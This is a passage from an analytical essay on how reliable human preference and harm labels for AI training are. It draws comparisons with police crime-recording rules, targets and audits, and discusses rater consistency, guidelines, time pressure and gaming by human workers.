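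A simpler explanation for the greeting scores may be that participants judged each greeting against the responses beside it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants scored up to four responses at a time by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", without seeing the number. The same greeting could get 100 beside a clumsy reply and 50 beside a warmer one. A preference label records only which response is better, so a score can change a lot without changing any label.

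### The harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6% for flipped harm verdicts comes from PluriHarms and is based on a different meaning of "inconsistent". They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of that rater's scores. But for PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had written versions of each request that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who scores five prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they become more harmful will tend to look less consistent than one who gives all five a 60.

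The less varied half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the less varied half, and 11 when they drew only from the more varied half. Seventeen is 11.3% of the 150 prompts. Adding the other 11 gives 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Many of the prompts were deliberately borderline, so a moderate shift in scores could easily change the majority verdict.

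Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors would not average out over many labels, because inconsistent raters leaned towards lower harm scores, but this evidence relies on the doubtful measure of spread. They also argue that a statistical model with a separate setting for each rater would not be enough, because the categories need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude but reword a question that produces constructed preferences. This argument holds only if the developer can tell the two apart, which is rarely possible with one or two scores per item.

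They also doubt that inattention explains everything, because inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. However, a rater who usually reads carefully may still not bother to do so for a greeting. They largely concede that human feedback may matter less as developers rely more on verifiable rewards, and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or whether filtering for consistency produces a better reward model.

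### Asking the same rater twice

A test-retest check, in which the same person judges the same item again, is more direct than searching for accidental repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one for preference labels. Ten raters returned after three days to judge 75 comparisons again, and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change. The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight, although with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

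If raters make the same choice twice in 68% of comparisons, there are two very different possible explanations. They might lean 80 to 20 towards one response in every comparison, since the chance of the same choice twice is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Or they might have settled views on 36% of comparisons and toss a coin on the rest, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. In the first case every label contains some information, and in the second most contain none. A single repeat can't distinguish the two cases, but ten sessions could, because raters would give the same answer every time in about 11% of comparisons if they leaned 80 to 20, and in about 36% if they tossed a coin whenever they had no settled view.

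Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran ten sessions over two weeks in which people chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time in uncontroversial cases and 86% to 88% of the time in controversial ones. Haste doesn't seem to explain the departures, since people took longer over those answers. People also departed from their usual choice more often when their other choices implied they gave the two patients similar priority. This looks more like a weak preference than no opinion.

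Individual raters can also be consistent over time while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a delay, in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. But agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37 on a statistic comparable to kappa. Each rater seems to have applied their own standard, although similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

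Asking raters for their reasons is a weaker check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the response they had turned down. People can evidently defend a choice they never made, so a sensible written reason is poor evidence of a prior preference. This doesn't make the original choices arbitrary, and some explanations still described the response the person had chosen.

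Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to describe a large group but not to judge individuals. For a rater whose true consistency rate is 68%, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the rater could appear to be guessing.

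How much instability matters depends on the raters' job. If the labels are evidence of public opinion, guesses add random error. When half of the raters favour A by 80% to 20% and the other half guess, the record will show 65% to 35%. On the extension model, unstable labels show up as disagreements with the developer. On the authority model, they may do no harm, since a close vote in a legislature is binding even if some members would have voted differently a week later.

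Like agreement between raters, a retest measures only reliability. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass, and so will two raters who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive.

### Other differences from crime records

Developers commission labels for training, so unlike a criminologist who inherits old police files, they can prepare for an audit before collection starts, for example by ordering hidden repeats of some comparisons. However, usually no outsider has a stake in whether a label is correct. A burglary victim may complain if there is no police report, but nobody outside the project is likely to notice a wrong label on a comparison of two poems.

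The buyer also writes the categories. A developer decides for itself what "harmful" means and can change the definition halfway through a project, whereas legislatures define burglary in laws that an outsider can look up. Even PluriHarms, which set out to capture differences in values, fixed the ends of its scale. It put a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100, and told raters to place everything else in between according to their own values. Unless the buyer discloses such choices, an outsider cannot tell whether a rater made a mistake or correctly applied an unusual rule.

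An auditor can show a prompt and its responses to another rater, or to the first one again, years later, whereas a burglary can't be repeated for a second officer to classify. Kirk and colleagues persuaded 530 PRISM participants to return after two years, but to judge new models rather than the old responses. For a fair second judgement, the rater needs to see the original conversation, competing responses and guidelines. Without the guidelines, which the published HelpSteer3 rows omit, an auditor could not tell whether a second rater reversed a label because the raters differed or because the instructions had changed.

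## Written guidelines and the discretion they leave

All police forces in England and Wales work from the same written instructions, the Home Office Counting Rules, which set out when officers must record a crime and under what heading. These rules are the closest thing in policing to a rater's guidelines, and because they are public, an outsider can compare them with the entries officers make.

Police forces that follow the same rules still don't always record the same things. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's watchdog for official statistics, spoke to nine forces, and most blamed the complexity of the rules for differences in interpretation. For example, some offences depend on whether a message is "grossly offensive", a phrase with no legal definition. One regional group of crime registrars, the officials who oversee recording in each force, agreed on a common approach to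 the phrase. A message that counts as a crime in that region may therefore not count in another.

Registrars can also put questions to a national registrar, whose answers go onto an online platform for all forces. In time these answers become a second set of rules. OpenAI's researchers created a similar set when they answered the InstructGPT raters' questions about edge cases. An auditor who had only the written guidelines might count a rater who followed those answers as mistaken.

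More detailed crime-recording rules are harder for officers to understand. Some police forces have a central unit finalise crime records, because a few hundred specialists at most are likely to apply the rules more consistently than thousands of frontline officers. London's Metropolitan Police has had such a unit for many years, but its recording has not improved recently.

### When the rules change

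Police forces used to record only the most serious crime in an incident. From 2017 they also had to record any stalking or harassment. In 2023 the Home Office went back to one crime per incident, with two narrow exceptions. Suppose 1,000 people a year report an assault, 200 of them also describe stalking by the attacker, and the assault is always the more serious crime. The police would have recorded 1,000 crimes under the original rule, 1,200 after the first change and 1,000 again after the second, even though victims' experiences stayed the same. Statisticians call such a jump a break in the series.

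Neither version of the rule gives a definitive count. The regulator heard that forces had over-recorded stalking and harassment because the 2017 rule was hard to manage, but one force worried that the 2023 rule would hide patterns in domestic abuse.

A break also affects audits, because inspectors measure recording accuracy as the share of crimes that officers should have recorded under the rules and did. New rules change which crimes officers should have recorded, so inspectors can't directly compare results from before and after the 2023 changes. Gloucestershire's accuracy appears to have risen from 86.0% to 97.6% between inspections in 2021 and 2023. The force had expanded its recording unit and trained its staff, but inspectors can't tell from the two figures how much of the rise came from that and how much from the new rules.

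According to the regulator, an earlier reform, the National Crime Recording Standard of 2002, made recording more consistent across forces. Such a reform can also make a force's figures less comparable over time, because a force that changes its habits to meet the standard may count the same incidents differently. The forces that improve most may therefore have the least comparable figures.

Crime statisticians can use a victim survey, which police recording rules do not affect. Developers usually have no such series for feedback data, but they can measure a break by having raters judge the same comparisons under the old and new guidelines. They would also need a second group of raters to judge twice under the old guidelines, because raters change some of their answers anyway. In the three-day retest of preference labels described earlier, raters changed 32% of their labels. If 40% changed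 when the guidelines did, ordinary instability could explain most of that. It would be better evidence that the new rule had an effect if the changes consistently favoured one kind of response, such as shorter ones.

### A rater's opinion or a developer's standard

Under some guidelines, raters give their own opinions, and under others they apply someone else's standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive labelling and the second prescriptive labelling. In Coyne's terms, descriptive labels suit a developer that wants evidence of what people think, and prescriptive labels are for when raters should stand in for the developer.

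Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups, and had each group judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

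The kappa values imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the first two percentages are less impressive than they look. Asking about "criteria" made little difference by itself. Raters given only a short definition disagreed as much as those giving a personal opinion, and on much the same posts, so they probably relied on their own views. A developer that defines "harmless" in a sentence may therefore be collecting raters' opinions while believing it has set a standard.

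The high agreement in the third group shows that raters applied the same standard, which could still be a bad one. Low agreement in the first group isn't necessarily a fault, because the question allowed for different answers. Röttger and colleagues think both methods have their uses, and object mainly to dataset creators who mix the two without disclosing it.

Each method takes a lot of work to do well. Prescriptive labelling needs guidelines that cover most cases, and a whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them. If a company publishes its guidelines, outsiders can read and dispute them. Descriptive labelling needs many raters for each item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected opinions from 641 people but on only 15 examples. HelpSteer3-Preference has three votes per comparison, far too few to show how the public divides on any one of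 them.

### Wording, beliefs and format

Smaller changes to the question can also change the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same object differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether the object breaks a rule based on that fact. If this holds for chatbots, "Does this response give medical advice?" and "Does this response break the rule against medical advice?" can get different answers. A developer that used answers to the first question to train a model to enforce the rule would then build an error into the model.

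*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used this sensitivity deliberately. It compared a neutral question with two that steered raters. One steered them towards judging an agent by the reward it had collected, and the other by how far its decisions fell short of the best available. The paper reports that training on labels from the steered questions more often led to near-optimal behaviour. This helps a developer that knows what it wants to measure, but it also means that the label partly reflects the question.

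Raters' beliefs about a system can also change their labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Priming some of them to think differently about the car's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A rater might, for instance, see a fast lane change as efficient if they think the car is capable, but reckless if they don't. An introductory sentence about what a chatbot can do is therefore part of the guidelines, even if it contains no instruction.

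The effect of format is harder to determine. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair, scoring each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing between the two. A student's scores and choice matched, counting ties, in only 60% of cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things.

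However, nobody in the study repeated the same format, and the earlier retest found only 68% consistency even when the format stayed the same, so much of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency. Many of the mismatches also involved a tie in one format, and students reversed their preference in only 12% of cases. A firmer result is that students agreed with one another about equally in both formats (kappa 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for choices), which is evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

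Weaker evidence suggests that a prompt's wording affects how people judge it. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to score the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. Average scores shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and it would be borderline after correcting for two tests.

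Developers also write instructions for the model that produces the responses, and these affect the labels even when the raters' guidelines stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one response leaning towards traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. Raters could therefore choose such a response more often.

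### The skip rule for Google's raters

GlobalLogic, a vendor that manages raters for Google, used to let them skip prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise", such as coding or maths. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that it no longer did. Android Authority quoted the new guidelines: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

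Letting raters skip difficult prompts can distort a dataset by leaving those prompts with few labels or none. If raters have to judge them anyway, the labels may reflect how clear and confident a response sounds. Suppose one response about a heart drug is fluent but gives the wrong dose, and another is clumsy but correct. If most non-specialists chose the first, adding more non-specialist raters would not correct the error.

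The new rule is easier to defend if the notes stay with the labels. A lay person can judge whether an explanation is clear, and a developer who has the note could use the label only as a judgement of clarity. But the training software described earlier would discard the note.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises a Guardian report, describes a rater who worked on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not "directly impact" its algorithms or models. On that account, a bad label distorts Google's measurements rather than its training data. It could still influence a model indirectly if the company uses those measurements to decide which version to release.

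According to Sarkar and Faik, an organisation collecting feedback data first chooses between descriptive and prescriptive labelling, then settles matters such as the raters' expertise and pay. The skip rule shows how one of these decisions can undo another. A vendor might recruit specialists carefully, but under the guidelines they might still receive questions outside their specialism.

Sarkar and Faik propose classifying the reasoning behind such decisions by the type of institution it resembles. In a profession, personal expertise makes a decision legitimate, while in a corporation authority lies with top management. The old skip rule fits the profession, and the new one arguably fits the corporation. To check this, an analyst could interview staff or count phrases such as "value for money" in company documents. Phrase counts are weak evidence, because companies write these documents with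 particular readers in mind, much as Garfinkel's clinic staff did. The classification also would not show which rule produces better labels. To test that, a vendor could randomly assign raters to one of the two rules and compare both sets of labels with specialists' verdicts.

### Measuring discretion

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much discretion raters have, using an analogy with judges, who also have to weigh principles that conflict. Their method starts with a list of principles and a pair of responses. For each principle separately, they record 1 if the first response follows it better, -1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. There are then three possible cases:

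- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

On this view, a rater has no legitimate discretion under consensus, because the principles already settle the choice. Under conflict, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. Under indifference, the rater can choose freely, but the principles can't explain the choice.

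Write Pref(c) for the value that principle c gives, and Pref(a) for the choice of rater a, also 1 or -1. Multiplying the two gives 1 if they agree and -1 if they disagree. Two measures follow:

Discretion arbitrariness = P(Pref(a) × Pref(c) = -1 for some c, given consensus)

Supremacy of c over d = P(Pref(a) × Pref(c) = 1, given Pref(c) × Pref(d) = -1)

The first is the share of consensus cases in which the rater goes against the consensus. The second is how often the rater sides with principle c when it conflicts with principle d. Here is an invented example with three principles:

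| Comparison | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Case | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Consensus | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | -1 | -1 | Consensus | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | -1 | Conflict | -1 |
| 4 | -1 | 0 | 1 | Conflict | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | -1 | -1 | Conflict | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference | -1 |

Comparison 3 might be between "Take an aspirin", which is more helpful, and "See a doctor", which refers the user to an expert. The rater goes against the consensus in one of two cases (comparison 2), so discretion arbitrariness is 50%. "Refer to experts" conflicts with "be helpful" in comparisons 3, 4 and 5. The rater follows "refer to experts" in comparisons 3 and 4, so its supremacy over "be helpful" is two-thirds.

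Buyl and colleagues then turn the supremacy figures into a score for each principle, using the same sigmoid formula that reward models use to score responses. A supremacy of two-thirds, taken alone, corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 between two principles' scores.

### How human labels compared with the principles

The researchers applied the method to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Their principles were 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on rules for chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, a role the researchers call the oracle.

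The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. The table shows how often different judges went against the principles when there was a consensus:

| Judge | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on each dataset | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% |
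| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The paper states that Llama-3 and Mistral both disagree with the consensus more than half of the time, but its figures for Mistral on HH-RLHF contradict this.

When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, annotators most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed every time. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data about harm.

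The two reward models ranked the principles much as the human labels did, with 14% to 21% of pairs in the opposite order. For the Llama and Mistral models trained with those reward models, 44% to 71% of pairs were in the opposite order, and unrelated rankings would give about 50%. The reward models seem to have learned the raters' priorities, but the language models do not. However, the researchers asked the language models to choose between responses, while RLHF had trained them to write responses, so the results don't show which principles the models prioritise when they write.

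### Principles the raters never saw

Nobody had asked the raters to follow these 21 principles, so the 28.9% rate doesn't show that they did their job badly. Anthropic had largely left them to use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The study therefore compares descriptive labels with a prescriptive standard that somebody else chose later. "Arbitrariness" is too strong a word for the difference, since a rater could have applied a consistent standard of their own.

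A "consensus" can also consist of a single principle. Each of the 21 principles made no difference in more than half of the comparisons. If only "be obedient" separates two responses, a rater who chooses the less obedient one because it is kinder is counted as going against the consensus.

The list of principles also affects the amount of conflict. Some conflicts are inherent in the list, since one principle puts the common good above individual rights and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Others depend on odd judgements by GPT-4o. In one example, a user says that some people being rich and others poor is just how America works. Five principles, including human equality and human rights, favoured a response about unequal opportunity. The other response only asked the user a question, but GPT-4o judged it better at avoiding professional advice. The comparison therefore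 counts as a conflict, although neither response gave professional advice.

Buyl and colleagues recognise that GPT-4o's own scores of under 1% are close to meaningless, because they compare the model with itself. Low scores for Claude and DeepSeek might mean that they judge as GPT-4o does, not that they apply the principles well.

Comparing people with language models is also difficult because the language models could answer that neither response was clearly better, and the researchers left those cases out, while every human label records a winner. If raters had no preference in 58% of the consensus cases and guessed, but followed the consensus in the rest, half of the guesses would go against it, giving 29%, almost exactly the reported figure. This assumption is extreme, but the data can't rule it out. Random guessing would also help explain why the reward models scored lower than the people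 whose labels trained them, since random errors tend to average out in training.

PKU-SafeRLHF sorts responses into 19 named categories of harm, so its lower human figure is expected given Röttger and colleagues' experiment. But the two datasets differ in many other ways. A fairer test of discretion would use the raters' actual guidelines, let raters declare ties, and have people check a sample of the oracle's judgements.

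### Recording the rule with the label

Buyl and colleagues had to infer the principles behind each label because raters seldom record them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a labelling method that records which guideline applied to each item. The paper identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required raters to specify the guideline. It points out that raters in that project also had to give a label, so they could choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. Wu's experiment, in which people defended choices they had never made, suggests that such justifications would often look convincing.

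A record of which guideline each rater applied would help an auditor. If two raters cite the same rule and reach different verdicts, the rule probably leaves room for judgement. If they cite different rules, the guidelines may need an order of priority.

Asking raters to record their reasons may also change their labels. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowdworkers judge the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their own background had influenced them. The exercise, which took 32 minutes on average, encouraged them to deliberate more slowly, and some changed their views. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many labels would have been different without the questions. A developer could find out by asking only a random half of its raters for their reasons.

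## Deadlines, pay and performance targets

An employer that wants a certain number of judgements a day may not allow enough time for careful ones. *The use of targets in policing* (Curtis, 2015), a review for the British Home Secretary, distinguishes a measure, which is a source of information, from a target, which is a level of performance to reach. Targets make statistics less reliable because the people who have to meet them often keep the records too. Suppose a police force records all 1,000 burglaries in its area and has to cut burglary by 20%. It can bring the recorded total down to 800 by preventing 200 burglaries or by recording 200 of them as something else.

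### The 2014 inquiry into police figures

A parliamentary inquiry into crime statistics began after James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, went to see his MP, who chaired the Public Administration Committee. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), a retired chief inspector listed ways officers could hide crimes. They could disbelieve the victim, record stolen goods as lost property, count break-ins to six cars in a street as one crime, or record an attempted burglary as criminal damage.

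Patrick said that officers in one London borough recorded clear robberies as "theft-snatch", a category the Home Office did not recognise. Some internal reports showed a 400% rise in street robbery, but a couple of days later the same reports showed no rise in robbery and many more theft-snatches. He had also reviewed sexual offence files and judged that about 80% of decisions to cancel a report as "no crime" were wrong, though this was one officer's analysis and not an independent audit.

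Some officers kept reports in a category for unconfirmed incidents and recorded a crime only after they had solved the case. This improves both the crime count and the share of crimes solved. If a unit solves 10 of 100 offences and leaves 50 unsolved ones unrecorded, recorded crime halves and the share solved doubles from 10% to 20%.

The witnesses knew of no written orders to do any of this. They described a target of 20% less crime that started in the Mayor's office and passed down the ranks until it affected appraisals, pay and promotion. Peter Barron, a retired detective chief superintendent, said the Mayor's office thought it was asking for 20% fewer victims, but senior officers took it to mean "Record 20% fewer crimes". In daily meetings, managers went through individual crimes looking for another way to count them.

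In *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014), the Public Administration Select Committee reported strong evidence that police under-recorded crime, especially sexual offences, and blamed numerical targets for giving them a reason to misrecord. The UK Statistics Authority had already withdrawn the figures' official quality mark, "National Statistics", as a result of the inquiry. The committee accepted that crime was falling, because the victim survey also showed a fall, but thought under-recording might have exaggerated the fall.

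It is harder to say how much of the misrecording was deliberate. Professor Hough said in the next session of the Public Administration Committee's *Oral evidence* that an officer who records a crime wrongly may have broken the rules on purpose, misunderstood them, or made what seemed a fair judgement. Patrick's contacts in the force blamed part of the problem on ignorance of the counting rules. Full Fact's *Police crime figures* notes that regular external audits of crime recording had stopped in 2007.

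Abolishing a target doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to meet it. The Home Secretary scrapped national police targets in 2010, and by 2015 most forces had dropped their own, but Curtis found that supervisors were still setting them for their teams. One chief inspector admitted, "I chase figures". Curtis was already a known critic of targets, and the 6,000 police officers and staff in the review's survey chose to take part, perhaps because they had complaints, so the survey can't show how common this was.

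According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), some forces have since become so worried about failing inspections that they recorded doubtful crimes to be safe. The inspectorate estimated that several were over-recording. Pressure can therefore lead to over-recording or under-recording, depending on which mistake gets people into trouble. The figures had still not regained their quality mark at the time of the review.

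### How people game a target

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, studied targets in England's National Health Service. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each health care organisation, and managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe three forms of gaming that were already familiar from Soviet factories:

| Form | How it works | Example |
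|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | Managers hold back, because a good result this year means a harder target next year | A wise Soviet factory director fulfilled 105% of the plan, but never 125% |
| Threshold effect | Performance gathers around the target, because doing better earns nothing | Ambulance services aimed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but no more |
| Output distortion | Staff meet the target at the expense of work it doesn't cover | A hospital saw new eye patients on time by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision |

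Bevan and Hood also count altered records as output distortion. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. An auditor might expose these changes by comparing the reported times with the original call logs. The same check at the eye clinic would find nothing wrong, because the hospital did see its new patients on time and the harm was in work that the target didn't measure.

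Targets may also do some good. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of people on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* argues that a small number of targets can improve policing if managers use them well. Curtis found little evidence from the public sector that targets caused improvements.

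### Time limits at GlobalLogic

Raters have described similar pressure. For a Guardian report in September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, the vendor with the skip rule. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces the report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that about six months into the job, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

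Halving a task's time limit can cut the time left for checking by more than half, because reading takes just as long. If a rater reads 250 words a minute, two responses totalling 1,000 words take four minutes to read. That leaves 26 minutes for everything else under a 30-minute limit and 11 under a 15-minute limit.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another rater, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but a supervisor later asked her to "just get the numbers done". A third rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, and had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, which he knew nothing about. The pressure to work fast came from timers and supervisors rather than from pay per task, since wages were hourly, starting at $16, or $21 for more specialised raters. GlobalLogic was also laying people off at the time.

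Some of the pressure to skip checks came from written guidelines. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes earlier guidelines for rating Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini chatbot: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked raters to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug, so a rater could have followed the guidelines and still let a wrong dose through after a quick search.

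GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian, and Google replied that ratings don't directly affect its models. Google had also told Android Authority that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content.

Ten people are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors. But the ten agreed that deadlines had become tighter, which is good evidence of pressure on at least some GlobalLogic projects, though their accounts can't show how that pressure changed the labels.

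### Spam in a Scale AI project

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on leaked documents from Scale AI, the vendor that also supplied most of HelpSteer3-Preference's raters. Between March 2023 and April 2024, "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI project in which specialists helped train Google's AI systems, received large amounts of what the documents call spam: gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors had instructions to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

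Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were removed came back by disguising their location. Clients asked for people with certain degrees, but a former manager said nobody verified the degrees. If spam earns the same as careful work, honest workers have less reason to stay careful. Bevan and Hood expect the same in public services, where honest staff learn that they are worse off for not gaming the system.

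Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivering data to customers. Both accounts could be true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and the company's reply is about what Google received. Finding out how much spam got through would require checking the delivered data.

### What researchers have measured

Studies of other kinds of labelling also show that working conditions affect quality. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on agreement, reports that people perform worse under strict time limits and that their answers vary more during long sessions without breaks. It warns against paying the same amount for every item when some are harder than others, because that rewards speed over care.

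*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) shows how careless work can raise the cost of data. The researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the answers of 23. This raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, making the crowdworkers more expensive than local students, who had cost $68.75.

That calculation depends on being able to recognise bad work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that standard methods of quality control don't apply to preference labels, which have no true answer to check against. A vendor that can't measure quality may end up managing quantities such as tasks per hour instead.

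Researchers have also tried to measure how many workers hand their tasks to an AI model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. A researcher who had noticed a single case would count, so this figure doesn't show what share of answers came from AI.

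Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used it for open-ended questions. Both figures are about writing, so they are weak evidence on preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing one, so workers have less to gain from asking a chatbot.

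AI use is also harder to spot in a preference label than in written text, because a choice between two responses has no writing style. The 44 researchers most often mentioned two warning signs, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion (28 each). HelpSteer3-Preference did ask raters for a sentence or two of explanation, but AI use can't yet be detected reliably even in longer texts.

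Labels that raters outsource to a chatbot could look better than honest ones because they can raise agreement between raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, so that two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If 30% of raters instead ask the same chatbot, and it always picks A, agreement rises to about 60%.

### Whether hurried labels lean one way

None of these studies shows that time pressure pushes preference labels in a particular direction, though there are reasons to suspect it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among common errors that raters find longer answers more helpful and prefer fluent wrong ones. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters short of time may rely on superficial features, and recommend reviewing unusually fast labels. But hurried raters might also guess more often.

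Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out when pressure would produce systematic distortion. They assume that the score a rater gives a response depends on the rater's state, s, such as rested or under strain. The reward model then learns from an average over all the states in which raters worked:

Share of votes for A = average over s of sigmoid(r(A, s) - r(B, s)).

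Suppose response A is short and correct, and response B is long and wrong. Rested raters choose A 60% of the time, and strained raters choose it 40% of the time. A wins with 55% of the labels if a quarter of them come from strained raters, but loses with 45% if three-quarters do.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If all raters work to the same deadline, their errors may be correlated. Even if the average correlation between raters' errors is only 0.01, the mean of 1,000 labels is only about as precise as the mean of 91 independent labels.

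Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. Most public evidence of strain comes from moderators of harmful content, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same workers may move between moderation and preference labelling. Rachael Sawyer, whom Bansal interviewed, described such a move. She began by rating summaries and short films and ended up moderating violent and sexual text and images full-time, with ten minutes per task.

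An experiment could distinguish guessing from a lean. A vendor would randomly give raters either 30 or 15 minutes for the same comparisons, then count how often they chose the longer response. These invented figures show the two patterns:

| Time limit and behaviour | Comparisons where the longer response is better | Comparisons where it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 70% choose it | 30% choose it |
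| 15 minutes, with more guessing | 60% | 40% |
| 15 minutes, with a lean towards length | 80% | 40% |

Guessing moves both figures towards 50%, while a bias towards longer responses moves them in the same direction. A study that used only comparisons where the longer response was worse would get 40% in either case, so its results could not show whether raters were guessing or biased.

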